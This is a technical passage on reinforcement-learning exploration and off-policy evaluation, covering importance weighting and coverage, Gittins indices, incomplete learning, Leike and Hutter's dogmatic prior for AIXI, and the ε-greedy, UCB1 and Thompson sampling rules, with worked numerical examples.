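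V̂ = (1/N) Σ [π_target(A_i | X_i) / π_log(A_i | X_i)] R_i.

The fraction corrects for how often the logger took each action. If the target always takes A and the logger took it with probability 0.01, each record of A gets a weight of 100 and every other record gets a weight of zero.

In 10,000 records, such an action appears about 100 times. A plain average of those 100 rewards has a standard error of about 0.05 when the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the most variable case. The weighted formula has a standard error of 0.07, because the number of appearances also varies. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N removes most of the difference.

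| Logging probability of the action | Expected appearances in 10,000 records | Largest standard error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | No estimate |

A hundred appearances are enough to tell a true value of 0.7 from 0.5, but ten are not.

The last row breaks the *coverage condition*, which requires the logger to give a positive probability to every action the target might take, in every situation where it might take it. If the logger never takes A, the formula returns 0 for a policy that always takes A, whatever A's true value. More records do not reduce this error. An evaluator checking a suspiciously low estimate would therefore get another low number and might wrongly take it as confirmation.

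A greedy agent's log is especially unhelpful because the agent takes only one action in each situation unless there is a tie. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators fail drastically on such logs. Logs from an agent that was still learning can also cause problems, even if it chose some actions at random. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that standard algorithms whose reward model is wrong may keep oscillating or settle on different policies in different runs, which can invalidate the usual confidence intervals.

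A designer who can still choose the logging policy must decide how often it tries each action. In one simulation by Douglas and colleagues, with 10,000 possible recommendations and a target policy that used the ten best, 1,000 records from a logger that used the ten highest estimates were as informative as 100,000 records from uniform random choice. But such a logger never takes an action that the estimates wrongly rate low. Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform choice minimizes the worst-case error when the designer knows nothing about the rewards or the target. For a target that always takes the same action, the best logger also takes that action every time, which amounts to a forced trial.

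### Coverage in long tasks

When a task has many steps, the weight for a whole sequence is the product of the weights for its steps. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) explains that one uncovered step therefore makes the whole weight undefined, and that modest variance at each step grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Suppose a logger in the ten-step hallway goes right with probability 0.5 at every step. On average, only one attempt in 1,024 follows the hallway to the end, so 10,000 attempts contain about ten useful ones, even though the logger took each individual action often.

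Other estimators avoid the product by combining steps from different attempts, but they need to know which state the agent was in. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves that hidden states can make the problem unavoidable. In the paper's example, an agent walks along one of two lanes that look identical, and the lane determines the chance of a reward at the end. The evaluator wants to know the value of always continuing, which depends on which lane the first step leads to. In the logged attempts, the agent often passes through gates that move it to a known lane, which erases the evidence about the first step.

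The logger takes every action with probability at least 1/6 and visits both lanes often, but only attempts without any gate are informative. These make up a fraction (1/3)(2/3)^(H−2) of attempts at a task of H steps. To identify the right value with 90 percent reliability, the best possible estimator needs 43 logged attempts when H is 4 and 143,982 when H is 24. Running the target policy would take seven attempts at either length. An evaluator who checks only the counts of single actions would not notice the problem.

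### What assumptions can add

When the records do not cover an action, the evaluator can still give a range for the target policy's value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target policy takes an unlogged action in 20 percent of situations, and the other situations contribute 0.4 to its value. Its value then lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the policy takes the unlogged action in every situation, the range is 0 to 1, the same as it would be without any records.

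*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) narrows the range by assuming that similar situations have similar average rewards. If two situations are a distance d apart, their average rewards may differ by at most L × d. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the logger took an action only in situations up to 0.5, and the action's average reward at 0.5 was 0.6. At 0.7, an L of 1 gives a range of 0.4 to 0.8, while an L of 5 doesn't narrow the range at all.

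A small L may be false, and a small dataset may not reveal this. Khan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset where they knew the true value. With 10,000 samples, the data contradicted L = 1 every time, so the method gave no range. With 1,000 samples, the data did not contradict it in 78.5 percent of trials, and only about half of the resulting ranges contained the true value or missed it by at most 0.01. Ranges computed without the smoothness assumption did so in 75 percent of trials.

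Even unlimited data can contradict the assumption only where the logger took the action. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026), which uses a similar assumption, explains that changing the outcomes of cases that never occur does not change the distribution of the data.

Data on similar actions can also be used to estimate the value of an untried one. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) describes each action by features, such as a product's category, and requires the logger to cover the features instead of every action. A shop could then estimate the click rate of a shoe it has never shown from those of other shoes. The estimate is unbiased only if the features carry the action's entire effect on the reward. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023) call this assumption unrealistic in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy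 Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*. If other shoes have a click rate of 4 percent and the new one would have 10 percent, the method returns 4 percent, and more records only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong estimate.

A fitted model of the rewards carries the same danger. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) compared estimators on about 10,000 real recommendations from a fashion website, where the target policy's click rate was known to be 0.00420. The model-based method gave a 95 percent interval of 0.00438 to 0.00474, which excludes the true rate. Weighting methods gave intervals that were about 20 times as wide and contained the true rate. Lee and colleagues recommend considering the assumptions behind an interval and checking how many records match the target policy. If each of K actions was equally likely to be recorded, a target policy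 that always picks one action per situation matches only about 1/K of the records.

Records from elsewhere may help when the local log contains no trials of an action. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses data from other domains to evaluate new actions and policies whose logs contain no randomness. For example, a hospital could use another hospital's results for a treatment it has never given, if enough about the treatment's effect carries over.

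The evaluator can also replace the target policy with one the log can support, for instance by multiplying the odds of each logged action by a fixed factor. *DOLCE* (2025) reviews methods of this kind. They can show whether the agent should take a rare action more often. If the agent has never taken an action, the action's odds are zero and stay zero when multiplied, so the new target avoids it too.

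## Choosing a prior that allows correction

An agent that has never tried an action can judge it only by its prior. The prior therefore determines whether the agent will try the action and possibly learn that the prior was wrong. Even an agent that reasons perfectly from a sensible prior can permanently miss the best action, and an agent with a badly chosen prior may never explore at all.

### Why the belief about an untried arm does not change

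Suppose the agent's prior treats arms A and B as independent, so that knowing B's payoff probability would tell the agent nothing about A's. Call the two probabilities θ_A and θ_B, and let D be the results of any number of pulls of B. Bayes' rule gives

p(θ_A, θ_B | D) ∝ p(θ_A) × [p(θ_B) × P(D | θ_B)].

The data appear only inside the brackets. Summing over all values of θ_B turns the bracketed term into a constant, so the agent's belief about A remains the prior, p(θ_A), however many times it pulls B. The agent's decision to keep pulling B adds no information about A either, because the agent based it on what it already knew.

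If the prior treats the arms as independent, only a pull of A can correct the belief about A. Pulls of B can also correct it if the prior links the arms, as in the earlier example where the two averages add up to 1.2.

### How promising an untried arm has to be

Suppose arm B pays 0.5 every round, and the agent knows this. Arm A is untried and pays either 1 every round, with prior probability p, or 0 every round. The agent multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ for each round of delay, so always choosing B is worth 0.5/(1 − γ).

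One pull of A reveals which kind of arm it is. If A pays 1, the agent stays with it and collects 1/(1 − γ). If A pays 0, the agent has lost one round and returns to B, which is then worth γ × 0.5/(1 − γ). Trying A is better when

p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p) × 0.5γ/(1 − γ) > 0.5/(1 − γ).

Multiplying by 1 − γ and collecting the terms in p gives p(1 − 0.5γ) > 0.5(1 − γ), or

p > 0.5(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.5γ).

The threshold is 0.05/0.55, or about 9.1 percent, at γ = 0.9 and about 1 percent at γ = 0.99. A patient agent will try an arm that is almost certainly worthless under its prior, because a bad result loses it one round's reward, while a good result raises its reward in every later round.

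If the agent can't switch back, a bad result leaves it with zero reward from then on. Trying A is then worth p/(1 − γ), which exceeds 0.5/(1 − γ) only when p > 0.5. The discount factor γ cancels, so the agent's patience doesn't affect this threshold.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can switch back to B after trying A, and its prior gives A a 5 percent chance of being good. It values trying A at 4.775 and staying with B at 5, so it never tries A, and its belief stays at 5 percent. If 5 percent of such arms are good, this is the right policy on average, although one agent in twenty misses an arm with twice the reward. If 30 percent are good, trying A is worth 6.15, and the agent gives up 1.15 on average by staying with B. The agent can't learn which rate is correct because it only observes rewards from B.

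### What the Gittins index guarantees

The *Gittins index* extends this comparison with a sure reward to arms of any kind. An arm's index is the sure alternative that would make the agent indifferent between taking it and continuing with the arm, as Scully and Terenin explain in *The Gittins Index* (2025). In the example, replacing the sure 0.5 with an unknown payment λ per round and solving for the point of indifference gives

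index of A = p/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

When p = 0.05, the agent prefers the untried arm to any sure reward below 0.34 per round at γ = 0.9, and below 0.84 at γ = 0.99. If the sure reward is 0.5, only the agent with γ = 0.99 tries the arm, although both agents expect a reward of 0.05 per round from it.

An index can also rank options differently from a calculation that looks only one step ahead. Scully and Terenin describe a searcher who already has a reward of 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two boxes. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. The searcher will keep only the best reward found. If the searcher could open just one box, the first would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But the second box has the higher index, 13 against 12, and opening it first is better when both boxes are available, with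 an expected total of 11.4 against 11.3. The searcher can still open the other box if the one opened first is empty, which favors starting with the larger, less likely prize.

According to the theorem John Gittins and David Jones published in 1974, always choosing the arm with the highest index maximizes expected discounted reward. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, give its conditions as independent arms, geometric discounting (the same factor γ for every round of delay) and an infinite horizon. An arm must also stay unchanged while the agent pulls another. The theorem lets the agent calculate each arm's index separately instead of planning over every combination of results from all the arms.

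The expected reward in the theorem is an average over the agent's own prior, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best arm, or that it will do well if the prior is wrong. Linked arms let an agent correct a belief about an arm it hasn't tried, but they violate the theorem's independence condition, so the index is at best a good approximation.

A fixed number of rounds breaks another condition. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives an example with two rounds and two arms. The first arm has an expected reward of 0 and a prior variance of 1, while the second has a slightly higher expected reward and a variance of 1/2. An index rule calculated for two rounds chooses the second arm once its expected reward exceeds 0.082, but starting with that arm is optimal only above 0.116. Between those values, the agent should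 try the more uncertain arm first, but the index rule chooses the other. In the paper's experiments with two arms and short runs, however, the index rule and the optimal strategy behaved almost identically.

For short problems, a designer may not need the index. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, calculated the exact optimal choice in every possible situation for two arms and up to 1,440 rounds, using a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

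### Optimal agents that never find the best arm

Economists noticed in the 1970s that an optimal learner may stop learning too early. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who can choose among a fixed set of prices but doesn't know how demand depends on price. Even a seller who experiments optimally may never learn the true demand.

For example, suppose B gives a reward of 0.5 every round, as before, and A gives a reward of 1 with probability θ, which is either 0.7 or 0.3. The two values are equally likely, and the agent's prior reflects this. Each success on A multiplies the odds in favor of 0.7 by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of successes and failures.

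To decide whether to continue with A, the agent can consider staying until failures have gained one more on successes. Let r be the expected discount by the time this happens. A failure on the next pull ends the wait at once, while a success means that the agent has to fall back two steps, so

r = γ[(1 − θ) + θr²].

At γ = 0.9, r is 0.345 if θ is 0.7 and 0.805 if θ is 0.3. Compared with B, each pull of A gains 0.2 on average if θ is 0.7 and loses 0.2 if θ is 0.3, so continuing with A is worthwhile when the odds that θ is 0.7 exceed (1 − 0.805)/(1 − 0.345), or about 0.30. The odds are 0.43 when A has one more failure than successes and 0.18 when it has two more, so the optimal agent permanently stops pulling A once its failures outnumber its successes by two.

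The probability that this ever happens to an arm that really pays with probability 0.7 is (3/7)², or 18.4 percent. The same calculation for more patient agents gives:

| Discount factor | Excess of failures at which the agent quits A | Chance of quitting A for good when θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 18.4% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.3% |

None of these agents has a false prior or reasons incorrectly. When the agent with γ = 0.9 quits, it still believes that A is the better arm with probability 9/58, or 15.5 percent, and A is in fact better for exactly that share of the agents that quit. It quits because the reward it expects to lose by finding out exceeds the discounted reward it expects to gain.

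Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, proved that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a general class of bandit problems, where the Gittins index gives the optimal strategy. Jacko points out that an agent must pull every arm infinitely often to be sure of identifying the better one. With discounting, later rewards count for less and less, so the agent has no reason to keep pulling every arm.

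An agent can also stop learning when it has a continuous range of actions. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, showed this for a seller who can set any price. In an example from *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), a seller can charge any price P between 0.5 and 1.5, and knows that the probability of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9P or 0.8 − 0.3P. At a price of 1, both formulas give 0.5, so the seller can't learn which formula is true from whether a customer buys.

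A seller who gives the second formula a probability of 2/3 and maximizes the expected revenue from the next customer will charge exactly 1. The belief then stays at 2/3 and the price at 1. The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses 6 to 8 percent of the achievable revenue whichever formula is correct.

A seller who doesn't start with exactly this belief can still drift towards it. Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, explain that as the belief approaches the critical value, the chosen price becomes less informative, so each sale moves the belief less. The belief can then become trapped near that value. They prove that this happens with positive probability even to an optimal decision maker who values future rewards, if the discount factor is small enough.

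An agent can avoid this trap while losing little reward. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who never charges a price at which the two formulas nearly agree identifies the true one exponentially fast. They also give two modified pricing rules whose expected total loss stays below a constant, however many customers arrive. *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) proves more generally that a decision maker can always learn everything the data could reveal while coming as close as desired to the optimal expected reward. Other policies with nearly the same expected reward behave very differently in the long run, so an evaluator can't infer from a near-optimal expected score that an agent will learn the truth.

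### The dogmatic prior

In these examples the agent has at least some chance of learning. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a prior that can prevent an optimal agent from exploring at all. They mainly study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI's prior gives some probability to every computable environment, and more to those that a shorter program can describe. AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, but researchers use it as a model of ideal behavior. It is ideal in the sense that no agent achieves a higher reward on average under this prior, although others may do better in a particular environment (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

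The length of a program depends on the programming language, so AIXI's designer has to choose one. For an agent that only predicts a sequence, this choice matters little, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that no such bound holds for an agent that acts.

Their construction starts from any computable policy π, such as "always pull arm B" or "do nothing", and any ordinary universal prior ξ. They scale rewards so that the value of a policy always lies between 0 and 1, and then define a punishing world ν:

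- As long as the agent follows π, ν produces the same observations and rewards as ξ, with the same probabilities.
- After the first action that departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever.

The new prior, called the *dogmatic prior*, is a mixture of the two. The punishing world has a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior has a weight of ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number. At ε = 0.1, these weights are about 0.909 and 0.091.

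While the agent follows π, each observation has the same probability under ν as under ξ. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same number, and their ratio stays at 1 to ε. After a million rounds, the agent still gives the punishing world a probability of 0.909.

At any point, departing from π is worth 0 in the punishing world and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most

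0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091.

Following π has the same value under both parts of the prior. If that value is above 0.1, following π is the only optimal action. The agent would keep pulling an arm that gives a reward of 0.11 per round even if another arm gave 1. It would consider other actions only if the value it expected from π were 0.1 or lower.

Patience does not help, for the same reason as in the two-arm example without a way back. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) later gave a version with weights of 1 − ε and ε, which covers more kinds of prior and leads to the same conclusion.

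In the punishing world, as with the decoys described earlier, the agent learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly but never tests its false belief about the alternatives. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit and whose policy gets every third bit right. It earns 1/3 on average and stays with that policy, although random guessing would earn 1/2.

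The construction applies to Bayesian agents in general if the designer can weight the possible worlds freely. It fails when the agent cares only about the next reward, because a later punishment then has no effect on its choice. Leike and Hutter also name an exception among Markov decision processes. An agent that knows it can always get from any state to any other cannot believe in a permanent punishment. If it also looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually performs as well as the best one.

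### Are such priors contrived?

Nobody would deliberately choose a dogmatic prior for a general learner, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes the programming languages behind it, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural. One proposed rule, which accepts only languages that short programs can translate to and from a standard reference language, can still admit a dogmatic language. Translating from the reference language into the dogmatic one takes at most 4 extra bits at ε = 0.1. In the other direction, the translator mainly has to contain descriptions of π and ε, which are short if the policy is simple. The rule also does not specify which reference language to use.

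An agent can stop exploring even without a rigged prior. In the calculation with arms paying 0.7 or 0.3, the prior was correct and gave both cases equal weight, yet the agent with γ = 0.9 lost the better arm 18.4 percent of the time. AIXI can also fail without a rigged prior. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not *asymptotically optimal* in all computable environments, meaning that in some of them the value of its policy never converges to that of the best policy. Leike and Hutter explain that a discounting agent has to start collecting rewards before it has explored enough, so it keeps the biases of its prior.

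A designer could also build something close to a dogmatic prior by accident. Suppose a control system for a chemical plant starts with a 90 percent belief that any departure from the approved procedure causes permanent damage. The belief is valuable if true, but as long as the system follows the procedure, its data will be the same whether the belief is true or false. A belief in permanent loss therefore needs support from outside the agent's own experience, such as engineering knowledge or a simulator.

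### Exploration that the prior cannot veto

The remedies make the agent explore more than its own expected reward would justify:

- **Thompson sampling** draws one possible world at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, about one draw in eleven comes from the ordinary prior, so the agent will not follow π indefinitely just because it fears punishment. Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal. "Choosing an exploration rule for repeated choices" explains how it works in bandit problems.
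- **Added exploration** interrupts the Bayesian policy with periods of deliberate information gathering. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent does this, and its average shortfall from the best policy tends to 0 in every computable environment, whatever programming language defines the prior.
- **Optimism** makes the agent judge an action by the more favorable of the worlds it still considers possible. A world in which deviation is harmless can then prompt a trial even if the agent gives it little probability.

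All three remedies are dangerous if the feared punishment is real. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Asymptotic optimality is also a weak guarantee. An agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap where every available policy is equally bad, because its own policy is then as good as the best one. Leike obtains a guarantee about total lost reward only by assuming, among other things, that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The section "When trying the action could do harm" discusses agents that can't recover.

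### Testing how much depends on the prior

An evaluator can replay the agent's records with different priors to see which estimates change. The table compares a uniform prior with a skeptical prior that has a mean payoff of 0.1 and the same weight as ten earlier pulls.

| Results from the arm | Estimate from the uniform prior | Estimate from the skeptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| No pulls | 0.50 | 0.10 |
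| 7 payoffs in 10 pulls | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 70 payoffs in 100 pulls | 0.70 | 0.65 |

If another arm has a known value of 0.5, a greedy agent with the skeptical prior would still reject this arm after ten pulls, while one with the uniform prior would choose it. After 100 pulls, both would choose it. But replaying fixed records understates the prior's influence, because the skeptical agent might never have made those 100 pulls. The evaluator should also run the whole learning process from each prior in a simulator. If the runs end with different policies, the prior has determined the outcome, and the designer has to justify that prior.

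For untried actions, the evaluator can calculate how far the prior is from the threshold at which the agent would try the action. In the first example, a prior probability of 5 percent was below the threshold of 9.1 percent at γ = 0.9 but well above the threshold of 1 percent at γ = 0.99. If a small change in the prior or the discount factor would reverse the decision, the evaluator should examine both values before relying on them.

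Beliefs about permanent loss need a separate check. If the agent believes that deviating leads to a reward of 0 for ever with probability q, it will deviate only when

value of deviating if all goes well > value of staying/(1 − q).

With values between 0 and 1, a current value of 0.5 and a q of 0.5 are enough to rule out every deviation. The evaluator can also build a simulated world in which the avoided action is harmless and better than the rest, and count how many runs discover this. An agent with a dogmatic prior will fail this test every time. It would pass a test that averages its reward over its own prior, because it is optimal by that measure. Leike and Hutter prove that, for a suitably chosen prior, even doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

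When the agent faces many similar actions, forced trials can test the prior. Suppose the agent gives each of several hundred untried actions a 5 percent chance of being good, independently of the others. The evaluator tries 20 of them at random, and 6 turn out to be good. If the prior were right, 6 or more good actions would turn up in only about one in 3,000 such tests. The designer can then raise the prior for the actions that remain untried.

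## Choosing an exploration rule for repeated choices

In the two-arm example, where A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.5, a greedy agent never chooses A again after an unlucky start of 0 from A and 1 from B. Four standard rules bring the agent back to A, but they differ in how soon they do so, how much reward they lose along the way, and what they assume about the rewards.

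### Random exploration

The *ε-greedy* rule replaces some greedy choices with random ones:

1. With probability 1 − ε, pull the arm with the highest average so far.
2. With probability ε, pull an arm picked at random from all K arms.

The agent therefore still pulls an arm that looks inferior with probability ε/K in each round. With two arms and ε = 0.1, it pulls A, the arm that looks inferior, about once every 20 rounds.

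Correcting the error takes about five pulls of A, or 100 rounds. Once B's average has settled near 0.5, A needs more successes than failures to overtake it. A starts with one failure, so its successes minus its failures must rise by two, from −1 to 1. Each pull of A raises this difference by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

After that, the agent continues to pull B once in 20 rounds, which costs 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per round for ever. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, avoid this linear regret by reducing ε over time. In round n they set

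ε_n = min(1, cK/(d²n)),

where c is a constant and d is no larger than the gap between the best arm and the next best. The expected number of random pulls then grows with the logarithm of n, so they become rare but never stop. A faster reduction would be unsafe. If ε_n were 1/n², the agent would make fewer than two random pulls on average in an infinitely long run, and it could again abandon A for good.

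The designer usually does not know the gap, and the formula is sensitive to it. For a gap of 0.2 and c = 5, roughly the value the proof calls for, the agent chooses at random for the first 250 rounds and in a quarter of rounds around round 1,000. Auer and colleagues compared several rules on seven problems. This rule, when well tuned, nearly always had the lowest regret, but no single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven, and results worsened quickly when c was poorly chosen.

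### Optimistic starting values

An agent can also choose greedily but start with estimates that are too high. Each arm's estimate then stays high until the agent has tried the arm often enough for the observed rewards to lower it.

The starting value has to carry some weight. If the first real reward simply replaced it, the agent would pull each arm once and get stuck as before. One way to give it weight is to count m imaginary pulls that all paid 1:

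estimate = (m + payoffs) / (m + pulls).

With m = 10, the unlucky start leaves A at 10/11, or 0.91, and B at 1. The agent pulls B until B has failed twice, which takes four pulls on average, and then returns to A. (In about 1 percent of runs B's second failure comes so late that the agent waits for a third.)

The agent can still abandon A for good, but only if A's estimate falls below 0.5, which requires 11 more failures than successes. After one failure, the probability of this is (3/7)¹⁰, or about one in 4,800. A larger m lowers that probability, but the agent then takes longer to give up on poor arms.

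This kind of optimism wears off, so if A improves after the agent has rejected it, nothing prompts the agent to try it again. *Continual Optimistic Initialization for Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Dey, Ault and Sharon, 2024) proposes a version that keeps renewing the optimism, so the agent never stops trying any action. This version beat existing exploration strategies on four of six benchmark tasks and matched the best of them on the other two. The section "Exploring when the payoff lies many steps away" covers optimism in longer tasks.

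### Upper confidence bounds

An *upper confidence bound* is the highest average reward that is still plausible for an arm given the data. Auer and colleagues' rule, UCB1, pulls each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest index,

index of arm j = average reward of j + √(2 ln n / n_j),

where n is the number of pulls so far and n_j is the number of those that went to arm j. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks when the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly when the agent pulls something else.

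After the unlucky start, both arms have the same bonus and B has the higher average, so UCB1 pulls B. The table shows the case where UCB1 takes longest to return to A, in which B gives a reward every time.

| Round | Index of A | Index of B if it always pays | UCB1 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.18 | 2.18 | B |
| 4 | 1.48 | 2.05 | B |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.96 | B |
| 6 | 1.79 | 1.90 | B |
| 7 | 1.89 | 1.85 | A |

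If B fails in round 3 or 4, which has probability 3/4, UCB1 returns to A in round 5. Otherwise it returns in round 6 or 7, with probability 1/8 each. More bad luck with A can delay the next return but cannot prevent it, because an arm's bonus grows without limit while the agent doesn't choose it.

The proof explains the form of the bonus. When UCB1 pulls an inferior arm in round t, at least one of three things must be true: the best arm's average is below its true value by more than its bonus, the inferior arm's average is too high by more than its bonus, or the inferior arm's bonus is still more than half the gap Δ. For given numbers of pulls, each of the first two has a probability of at most t⁻⁴, which is small enough that such errors add only a constant to the regret over the whole run. The third stops being true after 8 ln n/Δ² pulls of the arm. The expected regret is therefore at most

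Σ 8 ln n/Δ_j + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_j,

where both sums run over the inferior arms. For a gap of 0.2 the bound is 277 after 1,000 rounds, although an agent that pulled B every time would lose only 200. The bound starts to be informative after about 1,460 rounds. After a million it is 553, compared with a possible loss of 200,000.

Auer and colleagues also tried a variant that estimates each arm's variance and gives a smaller bonus to arms with steadier rewards. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

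### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data and the prior. For rewards of 0 or 1 and uniform priors, the agent repeats these steps:

1. For each arm with S successes and F failures, draw a random number from the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1), which is the posterior for that arm's payoff probability.
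2. Pull the arm with the highest draw.
3. Add the result to that arm's S or F.

After the unlucky start, the posterior for A is Beta(1, 2), with density 2(1 − x), and the posterior for B is Beta(2, 1), with density 2y. If the draw for A is x, the draw for B is lower with probability x². The agent therefore pulls A next with probability

∫₀¹ 2(1 − x) x² dx = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6.

If the agent keeps pulling B, its probability of pulling A tends to rise. As B's posterior narrows around 0.5, that probability approaches the chance that a draw from Beta(1, 2) exceeds 0.5, which is 0.5², or 1/4. The ε-greedy agent keeps pulling A with probability 1/20 until A's average overtakes B's.

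*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the two rules also explore different arms. One arm has given a reward in 600 of 1,000 pulls, a second in 400 of 1,000, and a third in two of five. The second and third have the same average, but only the third has so few pulls that it could still plausibly be the best. Thompson sampling chooses the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, whereas ε-greedy divides its random pulls equally among them.

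The difference matters more when there are many actions. In another of their examples, a commuter chooses among 184,756 routes through a road network and observes the travel time on each road taken. Thompson sampling soon chose routes nearly as fast as the best one. The ε-greedy rule learned far more slowly because most random routes provided little useful information.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can treat a reward of r as a success with probability r. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this step and gives an expected regret bound of order √(KT ln T) for K arms and T rounds.

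### How often nearly greedy agents fail

UCB1 widens its margin as the run gets longer. *Bandit Social Learning*, a 2023 paper by Banihashem, Hajiaghayi, Shin and Slivkins, shows that any rule that instead uses a fixed confidence level, such as the usual 95 percent, can fail permanently. In the paper's setting, a stream of decision makers each pull one of two arms and see all earlier results, so together they act like a single agent.

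Each decision maker gives arm a, which has n_a pulls so far, a score somewhere in the interval

average of a ± √(η/n_a),

and pulls the arm with the higher score. The number η sets the width. A width of zero gives the greedy rule, and η = 1.84 guarantees at least 95 percent confidence. Decision makers may use the top of the interval (optimism), the bottom (pessimism) or any point between, and may pick the point at random. A version of Thompson sampling with its draws cut off at the ends of the interval is included.

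The probability of failure is at least e^(−O(η)), so widening the interval reduces it exponentially at best and never to zero. Suppose that η = 1, the agent always uses the top of the interval, and A's first five pulls all return 0. A's score is then √(1/5), or 0.447, and it does not change while the agent ignores A. B's score approaches 0.5 and usually stays above 0.447, in which case the agent never returns to A. In general, slightly more than 4η failures in a row are enough to make the agent abandon A for good, and the chance of 4η failures is 0.3^(4η), or about e^(−4.8η).

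More initial data does not remove the problem when the arms are close. With N₀ samples of each arm, the better arm's average has to be too low by a few multiples of √(η/N₀) for the intervals to separate in the wrong order. An error of a given size becomes less likely as N₀ grows, but the interval narrows at the same rate, and the two effects cancel in the exponent. The full bound on the failure probability is

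p_fail ≥ C₁ √((1 + η)/N₀) × e^(−C₂(η + N₀Δ²)),

where Δ is the gap and C₁ and C₂ depend on how far the true averages are from 0 and 1. The term N₀Δ² shows that initial data does help when the gap is large. The bound requires N₀ to be at least a large multiple of η. A second theorem covers smaller samples under mild conditions on how decision makers treat the two arms. There the better arm may get a limited number of further pulls before everyone abandons it.

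**The width must grow with log T.** Over T rounds, a failure probability of e^(−Cη) adds about T × Δ × e^(−Cη) to regret. To keep this from growing with T, e^(−Cη) must shrink like 1/T, so η must be at least (ln T)/C. UCB1 does this because its bonus has the same form with η = 2 ln n. The extra width adds little regret. For decision makers who all use the top of the interval, the paper proves an upper bound in which the regret from failure falls exponentially with η, while the regret from extra exploration grows only in proportion to η/Δ.

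Pessimism does not help, because a pessimistic agent subtracts the most from the estimate that most needs checking, that of the arm it has tried least. Suppose η = 1, A has averaged 0.7 over ten pulls, B has averaged 0.5 over 100, and both averages equal the true means. The agent scores A at 0.7 − 0.32 = 0.38 and B at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40, so it chooses B, and each further pull of B tends to raise B's score. The paper proves that, given enough initial data, the lower bound on the failure probability of greedy agents also holds for any degree of pessimism, and the bound does not shrink as η grows.

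**A few optimists are enough.** Suppose each decision maker is independently optimistic with probability q, and the rest may even be pessimists. Optimists keep trying the better arm until there is plenty of data on it. The others see that data, their intervals for the arm narrow, and they choose it too. The exploration term in the regret bound becomes η/(qΔ). If 5 percent of decision makers are optimists, this term is 20 times larger than if all of them were, but regret still does not become linear if the optimists' η grows with ln T. Someone running many copies of an agent could get this benefit by making a few of them optimistic, but only if all of them learn from the pooled results.

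Further simulations used averages of 0.55 and 0.45, and of 0.51 and 0.49. Over 1,000 rounds, failures were common for greedy agents and became rarer as optimism increased. With more optimistic agents, the failures became clear only when the runs were extended to 10,000 rounds, so a designer who tests a fixed margin only in short runs may miss them.

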